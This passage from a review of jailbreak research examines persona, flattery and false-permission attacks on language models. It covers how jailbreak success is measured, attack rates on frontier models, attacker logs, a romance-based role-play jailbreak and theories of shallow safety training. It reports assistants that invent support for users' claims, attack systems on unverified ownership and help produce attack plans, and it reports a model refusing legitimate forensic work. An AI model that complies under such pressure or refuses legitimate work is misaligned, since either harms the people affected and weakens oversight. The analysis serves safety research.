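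The two personas have opposite attitudes to pleasing people but had almost the same effect, so agreeableness probably doesn't explain it. This sets the result apart from sycophancy. Perhaps any assigned identity would have the same effect. Bose notes that testing this would require a persona with no personality, such as a bare name. The result comes from one model, and the task is mild enough that many of the refusals look like *over-refusal*, where a model declines harmless requests. In those cases, the persona arguably improved the model's behaviour.

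Describing the reader instead of the speaker has a smaller effect, at most ten percentage points in Leite and colleagues' multilingual study of October 2025. One reason may be that models already wrote disinformation when the prompt didn't describe a reader. Zugecova and colleagues found that, in most cases, models did not refuse when the prompt contained a false narrative. They used only six narratives, all in English and about health or politics.

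However, the change in refusals may understate the harm. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier findings that personalisation can make disinformation more persuasive and machine-written text harder for detectors to recognise.

### What the judge counts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one attack in three ways. The attack wrapped 50 harmful requests in a science-fiction story with several characters and targeted three small open models. It succeeded 66% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 37% when a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes.

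Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the replies, so they cannot say which figure is most accurate. They suggest that the classifier may react differently to narrative text. This would be a particular problem for research on personas, because harmful content often appears as a character's speech, and a judge has to decide whether the fiction contains anything usable.

Searching for refusal phrases takes little compute, but it can count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. In the same tests, an attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time by this measure but 2.7% of the time according to the language-model judge. Many of the replies were neither refusals nor answers. Of 50 replies that the researchers checked from one model, 31 translated the request back into English. Zhong and Li's steered Llama also shows that a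 model can stop refusing without giving any harmful help.

The opposite mistake is to count a reply as safe when the model declines and then complies. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of successful attacks on a recent Claude model and found that roughly a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language before supplying what the user wanted. A search for refusal phrases would have counted many of these as safe. Punctuation can also cause errors, as when Bose's software at first missed gpt-oss-120B's refusals because they contained curly apostrophes and its list of phrases had straight ones.

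Language models used as judges differ in strictness, so using one does not give a definitive success rate. Franco had five such judges review every reply that an initial scorer had flagged as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of them, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. The number of judges that had to agree could also change which model looked safer. When one vote was enough, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against the newer Claude Fable 5.1. When all five had to agree, the rates were 1.4% for Opus and 4.1% for Fable.

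Developers and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after Anthropic released it, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

### Repeated attempts

A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

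P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a persona prompt works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten independent attempts and about 87% in 100 (1 − 0.98^100). Two papers could therefore report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same prompt and model if one measures success per attempt and the other counts any success in 100 attempts.

In practice, successes may accumulate more slowly over repeated attempts, because some requests are harder than others. In the extreme case where a prompt always works on two requests out of 100 and never on the rest, the average success rate is still 2%, but repeating the prompt gains nothing. Franco's results suggest that requests do differ in difficulty. One of his attacks rewrote each prompt in up to three rounds, using the model's replies as feedback. About half of its successes against Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round.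 If all requests were equally difficult, each round would have produced roughly a third.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If an attack counts as successful when any of 100 attempts is flagged, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, with independent errors, would produce an 87% success rate against a model that never complied.

A fair comparison also gives bare requests the same number of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B once each, with no jailbreak, the success rate was zero by all three of their scoring methods. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, the rate was 50% according to the language-model judge and 100% according to the search for refusal phrases. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant, so even 50% may be too high. Still, a persona prompt that succeeds on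 half of all requests after 100 attempts may work no better than repeating the bare requests.

The number of attempts can also affect which attack looks best. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that kept rewording the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than the science-fiction story when it could use up to 25 replies and the story could use only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies, the story's success rate was 50 points higher. They had also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

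Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances, but each turn depends on the ones before it, so the formula doesn't apply. A person who could adjust Shah and colleagues' prompts and continue the conversation got harmful replies to nearly all the questions, including some on which the automated attack had done poorly when judged by its first reply. A single-reply test can therefore underestimate how well a persona works for a patient user.

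### Frontier models in 2026

By the second half of 2026, stock role-play prompts almost never worked on the best-protected models, though attacks that adapted to the model's replies still sometimes did. Franco's figures for three Claude models are the most detailed. He used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if four of five judges agreed.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
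|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, one of them role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row combines role-play with methods such as encoding the request, so it gives only an upper limit on how often role-play succeeded. Franco made 46,956 attempts on each model, or 7,826 per template. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful replies and Fable 5 gave 17. If all of them came from the role-play template, it would have succeeded about 1.0% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5.

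This is good evidence that old, widely shared role-play prompts no longer work on these models. It is weaker evidence about personas in general, because an attacker can write a new one. The persuasive rewordings, which included role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical cases, worked far more often than the templates. Fable 5.1 did much worse on them than its predecessor. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the gap, but the result is still a reason not to assume that each release is harder to manipulate than the last.

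Blank replies make the models harder to compare. Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91% of the attempts in the last two rows, and Fable 5 on only 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, repeated rewording succeeded about equally often, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. A blank could come from the model declining to reply or from an outer classifier blocking the reply, so it is not clear evidence of trained refusal. Franco did not try to reproduce a finished product's full safeguards, such as output filters and monitoring, which he expects would reduce these rates.

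Gemini 3 and GPT-5, like Claude, resist fixed attacks better than adaptive ones. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100, with higher scores for greater resistance. Gemini 3 scored 94.9 against direct jailbreaks but 20.0 against jailbreaks whose prompts were revised in response to refusals. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 75.0, and Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 and 96.0. Testing only the direct jailbreaks would have made the three models look about equally safe.

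Some frontier models are much weaker than others even against attacks that do not adapt. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) randomly combined 67 techniques into 1,000 jailbreaks and had an expert assemble 500 more. They called a jailbreak *universal* if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, 63 of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

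Personas were among the 67 techniques, but the published counts do not separate their effect from that of the others. The two models with no recorded successes may still be vulnerable, because a method that never works in 1,000 random trials could have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a validation sample, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

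GPT-5.6 Sol looks much weaker in OpenAI's own tests, where it refused 59% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. This need not conflict with Timm and colleagues' results. OpenAI presents the 59% as a measure of the model's own refusals and describes GPT-5.6's main improvements as changes to the classifiers around the model. Timm and colleagues tested the model through OpenAI's public service, where such classifiers could block requests the model did not refuse. They also required one jailbreak to work on most of the requests in an area, which is much harder than getting past the model on some of them.

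With GPT-6 Astra, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI says the model is also more robust over longer interactions, which matters for personas that a user builds up gradually. However, these tests cover only cybersecurity, and the figures combine role-play with other jailbreaks.

Anthropic's reports on its own models also show progress with exceptions. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, whose outer classifiers it deliberately set to block even some harmless requests. This is compatible with Franco's 7.63%, because he counted any harmful reply in ten broad categories and did not reproduce all the outer safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Persona attacks can use system prompts, as Shah and colleagues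 did whenever a model accepted one.

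## Evidence from real misuse and outside tests

Real attackers choose their own requests and forms of pressure, rather than the ones a researcher picks for an experiment. They usually want a working program or a finished plan, which takes a long conversation. Some of the best evidence of their methods comes from conversations they accidentally left behind. Flattery and elaborate characters are less prominent in these conversations than the research might suggest. More often, the user tells the model that the work is allowed.

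### Prompt logs that attackers exposed

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws on a large collection of such logs from attackers. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

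Cisco Talos found that, most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. Users said that they owned the equipment they were attacking, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trick prompts. The analysis does not give the number of logs or attempts, so "most of the time" is the researchers' impression and cannot be compared with an attack success rate.

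This seems to contradict Abbas and Xu, whose five models all rejected an unsupported claim to be their developer. But hardly any users are a model's developer, whereas most people who ask a coding assistant to test a website probably own it or work for the owner. A model that believed none of them would be of little use to security professionals. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that "the models are in a tough spot" because they have to support people whose job is to look for vulnerabilities.

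Refusing can also cause harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face, in which the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data and delayed the response. The logs also include at least one apparently legitimate researcher, whose instructions listed which systems a real bug bounty did and did not cover. The model rightly cooperated. In other cases, Cisco Talos could not tell whether a user was working for a real client or had invented one, so some of the compliance in the logs may not be a failure.

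### How models responded to claims of permission

One Brazilian operator's 64 sessions show that models treat the same kind of claim inconsistently. The assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and refused to build a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the operator said only that the site or server was his, and the assistant attacked it. It tried about 1.9 million passwords on one login page, without success. Some of the inconsistency may be because some requests were more obviously harmful than others. But the assistant had no more evidence of ownership when it helped than when it asked for proof.

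A user's claim can also overturn an objection the model has already made. Another user in the logs planned to send what looked like an account update to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which ones still worked. Many of the addresses belonged to another company's shoppers, and the assistant called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user disputed the law, the assistant conceded some points but kept its main objection. He then said that the addresses came from former users of his own site, and the assistant reversed its position completely, concluding that the plan no longer raised an ethical question.

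The user's claim, if true, would have been a good reason to reconsider. The reply looks sycophantic because the assistant then invented support for the claim. The data files were named after other companies and products, and the assistant suggested that the names were merely internal labels, which the user had never said. Cisco Talos found that the files contradicted that explanation.

Saved instructions can carry a claim of permission into each new conversation. A Russian-speaking fraudster recorded in his assistant's memory that he was a professional security tester, that every target had given prior approval and that the assistant should not refuse. These instructions resemble the user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, although those profiles contained no request to drop any rules.

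The logs also show attackers assigning personas to models, but in the clearest example the persona did not work on its own. A Spanish-speaking attacker set up an agent with the persona of a criminal hacker, including a name, a memory and standing instructions. The model still objected when he asked it to look for weaknesses in an app. He spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual safeguards, which did the work quickly. Attackers who can switch models have less need to manipulate a well-defended one, which limits how much better refusals can reduce misuse overall.

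Refusals sometimes came too late. One user said he was testing his home network's protection against floods of traffic, and the assistant asked some questions about the target before building the tool. The assistant started to object only later, as nearly 2,000 Android televisions connected to it. It kept objecting, but the user already had the basic tool.

Nobody has rerun the attackers' prompts from these cases without the claim of permission, so some of the models might have complied anyway. The best substitute for that test is a case where the model refused, then complied after the attacker claimed permission, which Axios reports was common. Even then, the model might have complied if the attacker had just asked again.

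### Posing as a security firm

In November 2025, Anthropic described a more ambitious use of the same tactic. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and got Claude to treat the work as defensive testing.

The deception described the people Claude was talking to and also gave Claude a job, so it combined a claimed identity with something close to an assigned persona. Role-play of this kind is hard to recognise because Claude often plays the same role honestly. A security tester's assistant hardly differs from the Assistant persona itself, which makes it less conspicuous than the shopkeeper who gives codes to everyone.

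The attackers also split the operation into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own, a tactic Talos also found in its logs. The tactic requires neither flattery nor a persona, and the published account does not separate its effect from that of the false identity.

### The Government Accountability Office's tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested safeguards by posing as an ordinary customer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), completed in October and released in November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly chose two of them for a scenario about a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and gave the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered some kind of safeguard in all four at first, but in less than 12 hours each produced information that GAO judged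 sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts taken from a government standards body, a research organisation and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adapting each message to the previous reply, and got past the safeguards. Franco's tests of Claude models followed the same pattern.

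GAO describes its methods only as common ways of bypassing safeguards, so readers can't tell whether social pressure or an assigned persona got past them. In a letter quoted in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. If GAO's testers did this, their method was close to the false claims in the Talos logs.

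Claiming a false purpose has worked in other outside tests. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that when ChatGPT refused questions on harmful subjects, researchers easily got the information by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. These explanations make the request sound more innocent but give the user no authority.

GAO checked whether the answers were usable more carefully than most jailbreak studies, which leave that judgment to a judge model. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander, visited suggested locations and checked whether they could buy the materials. They found mistakes in the plans. One put roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro, and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target. GAO still considered the plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out,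 though success was not guaranteed. GAO also notes that none of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

Four tests are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform once and did not disclose which one produced which result. If all four platforms had the same chance *p* of failing under this much effort, the chance of four failures in four tests would be *p*⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.47. The result is compatible with any failure rate from about half to 100%, and we can learn almost nothing about a particular platform's rate from one test. The companies have also changed their models and safeguards since the tests in April 2026, and GAO has not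 published a repeat.

OpenAI's review of the ChatGPT conversations shows how much the result depends on the unit of measurement. According to Brinsa, the company found that three of 325 replies fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of less than 1% per reply, in a test that GAO counted as a complete failure. Those three replies may have contained most of the harmful material, or many individually acceptable replies may have added up to a plan. OpenAI and GAO may also have disagreed about what was harmful. Determining which explanation is right would require the transcripts, which GAO has good reason not to publish.

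The outer safeguards were also slow. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate. A suspension that late might keep an attacker from getting more help, but he would already have the plan.

### A persona that depends on the user's affection

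The false identities in these cases provided a justification for the requests. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) analyse a prompt that relies on emotional pressure instead. This widely discussed role-play jailbreak, written mainly for Claude, casts the model as someone in love with the user. Within the story, a refusal is a betrayal that could end the relationship.

A prompt like this combines both kinds of manipulation. The persona replaces the Assistant with a character who has no rules of her own, and the relationship gives that character a strong motive to please. The equivalent in the shop would be a customer who tells the assistant to play his devoted partner and makes the discount code a test of her loyalty. Ackles and Whitson argue that training on human preferences makes models vulnerable to this, because a model that has learned to seek approval will respond to the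 threat of losing it. On this view, the attack exploits a behavior that training successfully produced, and teaching a model to be more attentive to users could make it more vulnerable.

Ackles and Whitson compare the prompt line by line with the sociologist Evan Stark's account of coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. Stark's categories include isolating the victim, imposing an identity and presenting control as affection, and they find counterparts to several of these in the prompt. They take no position on whether a model can suffer. They argue that the interaction has the structure of coercive control either way, and that researchers miss this when they grade single replies.

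The analysis usefully describes how the prompt is organised, but it is a close reading of one document and includes no measurements. Ackles and Whitson acknowledge that not all of their conclusions apply to other jailbreaks. Their evidence that the prompt works comes from the person who distributes it, who posted examples of prohibited output from Claude Opus 4.6 and considers the romance essential. But the prompt also contains other devices, any of which might account for its success.

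Earlier experiments give the argument some indirect support. Danilov and colleagues found that emotional validation persisted in assigned roles, which suggests that a persona need not weaken the tendency to please. Meincke and colleagues measured a unity effect, which fits the idea that a close relationship inside a story can raise compliance. But a declaration of love is a very obvious form of persuasion, and obvious persuasion sometimes backfires with newer models.

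The method may also be becoming outdated. Ackles and Whitson note that the distributor recommends this version for Claude Opus models before Opus 5.5, and that his prompts for Opus 5.5 use forged policies instead. If he switched because the romance had stopped working, attackers may be moving from affection to false authority. He may equally have switched because forged policies worked better on all the models.

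An experiment could fairly easily separate the effect of the persona from that of the affection. Researchers would give a model the same forbidden requests under four conditions: the persona in a romance with the user, the same persona as an acquaintance, the Assistant with an affectionate user, and the Assistant with a neutral user. If combining persona and affection has an effect of its own, the first condition should raise compliance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

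### The attempts nobody counts

Researchers can test which framings work by writing their own prompts, but they need field evidence to see which ones attackers use and how attackers argue, start again and change models over hours or weeks. Studies that test only elaborate characters would miss most of what Talos found.

The field evidence doesn't show how many people tried to misuse a model in total. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to help with a crime, and the 980 it refuses give up. Those 980 leave behind short conversations but no criminal tools, so investigators who find attackers through their tools will mostly recover logs from the other 20. The model will appear to fail nearly every time, even though it refused 98% of the people who asked. The actual logs do contain refusals, as does another set described in VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation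 and Data Theft*, in which Codex declined to scan live targets without authorisation. But the people refused in these logs had already got help with something else, or got it later.

The Talos sample also includes only attackers careless enough to expose their logs, and more careful attackers may use different methods or succeed more often. Everyone in the sample was using AI for computer work, where a claim to have permission is especially plausible. The same claim might be much less effective from someone asking about poisons.

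Developers are better placed to estimate a rate because they can see the conversations that ended in refusal. They could randomly sample requests in which the user claimed to have permission and report how often the model complied. They would still have trouble telling which users were lying.

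## Why safety training does not remove the weakness

Developers have trained models against role-play prompts since the first months of ChatGPT, and the old prompts now rarely work on the best-protected models. New characters, plausible lies and long, gradual conversations still sometimes work. Researchers have offered several explanations, which have different implications for how much further training can help.

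### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early and influential explanation, part of which is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can write a prompt in which these goals conflict. Suppose the shop's customer tells the assistant to play a generous shopkeeper and never leave the role. If the assistant refuses to give out the staff code, it disobeys an instruction and breaks off a story at an unlikely point, and training has discouraged both.

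The other part is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design jailbreaks. They tried about 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, with 32 harmful requests based on the two developers' safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. One method exploited instruction-following by restricting the model's wording to make a refusal hard to express. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 25% of the requests under these restrictions, and to none when the researchers reversed the restrictions.

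Gaps in safety training can widen as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read requests written in a simple text encoding, and gave harmful replies to only 3% of them. The more capable GPT-4 could read them, and gave harmful replies to 34%. Its safety training had apparently missed this ability. GPT-4 was better at resisting a familiar character, and the success rate of the strongest role-play prompt fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4.

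*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combinations. A model that resists several techniques one at a time may fail when a prompt uses them together, because the combination is further from anything in its training. In the 2023 results, for example, three techniques used separately got harmful replies from Claude 1.3 to 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests. Together they got harmful replies to 21, so at least four requests must have worked only with the combination. The customer who praises the shop's assistant, claims to be the manager and then proposes a game is also combining techniques, so testing each one alone may overstate how well the assistant would resist them.

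Competing objectives apply to sycophancy as well as to personas, because training can reward agreement with the user even when it conflicts with a rule. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also puts claims of an educational or research purpose in this category, because they strengthen the case for being helpful. Mismatched generalisation fits personas better, because users can always invent a character that was not in the training examples. It could also explain failures under social pressure, if safety training includes few long or emotional conversations.

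This account is too flexible, because it can explain almost any failure after the fact. A role-play prompt, for example, fits both parts of it, since staying in character competes with refusing and the character may be unfamiliar. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still do not understand well why particular attacks succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm it only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their models private.

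A developer could separate the two causes by training a model to refuse in the voices of 10, 100 or 1,000 characters and then testing it on new ones. If gaps in coverage cause the failures, they should become rarer as the number of characters grows. Failures should depend more on how strongly training rewards staying in character if competing objectives cause them.

### The first words of a reply

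Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training. When they began its replies with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

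The pretrained model had learned from ordinary text that a passage that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by making the opening words of a refusal very likely and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

To find out whether models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions at each token of a harmful reply. For a request *x* and a reply *y*, they calculated

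D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here y_<k is the part of the reply before token *k*, so the formula measures how differently the two versions would choose the next token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful reply was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful reply, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

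Training methods encourage this. People who write sample replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. In RLHF, the reward depends on replies the model writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful reply, so training can rarely penalise what would come next. Safety training is also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens again changed most.

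An assigned persona can get past a shallow safeguard because it affects how the reply begins. For example, a model playing a pirate would not open with the formal apology that usually starts a refusal. Praise might have a similar but milder effect, since the natural reply to a compliment is thanks. Both claims are inferences, because Qi and colleagues changed the opening more directly, such as by writing it themselves.

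Franco, and separately Bosco and Srinivasan, saw other models begin a reply cautiously and then comply, which suggests that a cautious opening does not always determine the rest of the reply. A safeguard that acts only on the opening would miss these cases even when it works as intended.

Later work has tried to make refusal depend less on those first words. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust to common exploits. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, though it cites the 2024 paper for this claim. In its method, the model assesses the request and makes an explicit decision before answering. Training then changes the model's behaviour throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision.

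After the decision whether to comply, the safety-trained and untrained versions of a model become alike again. If a false claim of permission leads to the wrong decision, there may be little to stop the rest of the reply. Writing out reasoning before answering does not reliably prevent this, since the reasoning models in the 2026 persuasion study did so and still complied more often under pressure.

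### A persona that is unlikely but not impossible

Deeper training might still leave some chance of the wrong character appearing. In the formula for RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a positive factor, which can make a reply extremely rare but not impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring a rare behaviour back.

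They describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

The weight *w* (α in the paper) is the bad component's share before any prompt. For role-play jailbreaks, P₋ could be a persona without rules and P₊ the Assistant.

Now suppose a prompt contains sentences typical of that persona, each *k* times as likely to come from the persona as from the Assistant. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds of the persona by *k*. After *n* sentences,

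odds = (w / (1 − w)) · kⁿ

The persona is as likely as the Assistant when the odds equal 1. Solving for *n* gives

n = ln((1 − w)/w) / ln k

If ln k = 0.5, each sentence multiplies the persona's odds by about 1.65. A persona with a prior weight of one in a thousand then reaches even odds after about 14 sentences. If further training makes it a thousand times rarer, the user needs about 28 sentences, which is only about a paragraph more. In either case, about nine more sentences raise the persona's probability from 50% to 99%.

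Wolf and colleagues' theorem has the same form, but replaces ln k with β, a lower limit on the average evidence that each sentence provides, measured as a KL divergence. They also calculate how much some other defences help. If the developer generates *N* replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the user needs about ln N/β more sentences, which is nine for the best of 100 with the numbers above. A protective system prompt increases the number of sentences needed in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the Assistant, so the user has to write more to overcome them. The user can avoid this extra writing by starting a new conversation.

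Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad component, and filled the original model's prompt with sentences the copy had written. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy, roughly as the theory predicted. A system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the models and traits they examined, β was between 5 and 20, far above the 0.5 in the example.

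These values may overstate how easily a user could bring back a dangerous persona. Being disagreeable doesn't break any rule, and the copy had trained on a narrow set of statements, which may have made its writing unusually easy to recognise.

β was also about five times as large for the RLHF-trained model as for the pretrained one, which may mean that safety training partly defeats itself. A possible reason is that a well-trained Assistant hardly ever writes a rude sentence, so a rude sentence is strong evidence for another character. Suppose training cuts *w* from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ but also raises ln k from 0.5 to 2.5. The number of sentences needed to bring out the persona on purpose then falls from 14 to about 6, even though the persona is rarer in ordinary use. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

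### Whether models add up evidence in this way

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt and that it remains distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. Post-training could change the personas themselves, so that a model playing a villain still declines to help with a real crime. The model would then lack the bad component that the theorem requires. Danilov and colleagues found that many of the Assistant's features stay active in assigned roles, which makes this outcome plausible, though they did not test refusal.

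The simple formula also gives every sentence the same weight, however long ago it appeared. This fits poorly with the finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message. Suppose that each new sentence multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by *d*, a number below 1. However long the prompt, the total evidence cannot exceed

ln k · (1 + d + d² + …) = ln k / (1 − d)

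With ln k = 0.5 and d = 0.9, this limit is 5. A persona with a prior weight of 10⁻³ needs 6.9 to reach even odds, so it never does. If d is 0.95, the limit rises to 10, and the same persona reaches even odds after 23 sentences, compared with 14 when d is 1. A persona with a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ needs 13.8, so it still never reaches even odds. Under this assumption, making a persona rare enough would block this route completely.

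Forgetting also has a disadvantage, because the model's earlier refusals would fade along with the user's earlier sentences. It does not protect against a single very strong cue either. At the top of Wolf and colleagues' range for β, one sentence provides 20 units of evidence, enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. Lu and colleagues' results do not give a value for *d*, because a position on the Assistant Axis is not the same as a persona's weight in a mixture. Researchers could estimate *d* by placing the same in-character sentences at different distances before a request and measuring how quickly their effect declines.

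Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and an ordinary user may never find it. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not a separate classifier applied to the model's output. It therefore does not imply that every safeguard will fail, and it is compatible with the low success rates of stock role-play prompts against recent Claude models.

This argument applies mainly to personas. Extending it to sycophancy would mean treating an over-obliging Assistant as another character, one that praise makes more likely. Nearly any failure would then count as a change of character, and there would be no distinction between complying as the Assistant and complying as someone else.

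### Abilities that developers want to keep

Training a model to avoid role-play and deference altogether would make it less useful to novelists, to companies that give their assistant a name and manner, and to users who are right when they correct it.

Claude 1.3 is an early example. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful role-play. They report that it resisted every role-play attack, although their table shows a 9% success rate for one of them. It also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play prompts. The training did not make it safe in general, because at least one of the other attack methods worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

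One control request is not enough to estimate a rate of over-refusal. Better evidence of the downside comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained a Llama model only to resist persuasion and found that it almost stopped accepting valid corrections on safety questions. Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B suggest some over-refusal even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. Neither study reports how often current models refuse harmless fiction, which would be the most direct measure for role-play.

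How much over-refusal is worth accepting depends on the harm at stake. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the people who claim a professional need are lying, and that helping one liar does *H* times as much harm as helping one honest person does good. Refusing everybody is the better policy when qH is greater than 1 − q, which means when

q > 1 / (1 + H)

If H is 9, refusal is better only when more than 10% of claimants are lying, but if H is 999, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A model can therefore reasonably ignore credentials when someone asks about weapons of mass destruction and accept them when someone wants to test a website.

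This trade-off is hard to avoid for claimed identities, because an honest user and a liar can send the same words, and training cannot teach a model to tell identical conversations apart. Role-play is easier to handle. The shop's assistant can play a generous shopkeeper and still withhold the staff code, because its system prompt already forbids sharing it with customers, who therefore lose nothing they were entitled to.

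Tan and colleagues' experiment suggests that training can reduce sycophancy by teaching a model to tell good corrections from bad ones, but that this works much less well when the model does not know the right answer. Deference and role-play are useful, which is a reason to expect some weakness to remain, but their usefulness does not justify all the weakness in current models.

### Training that carries over poorly

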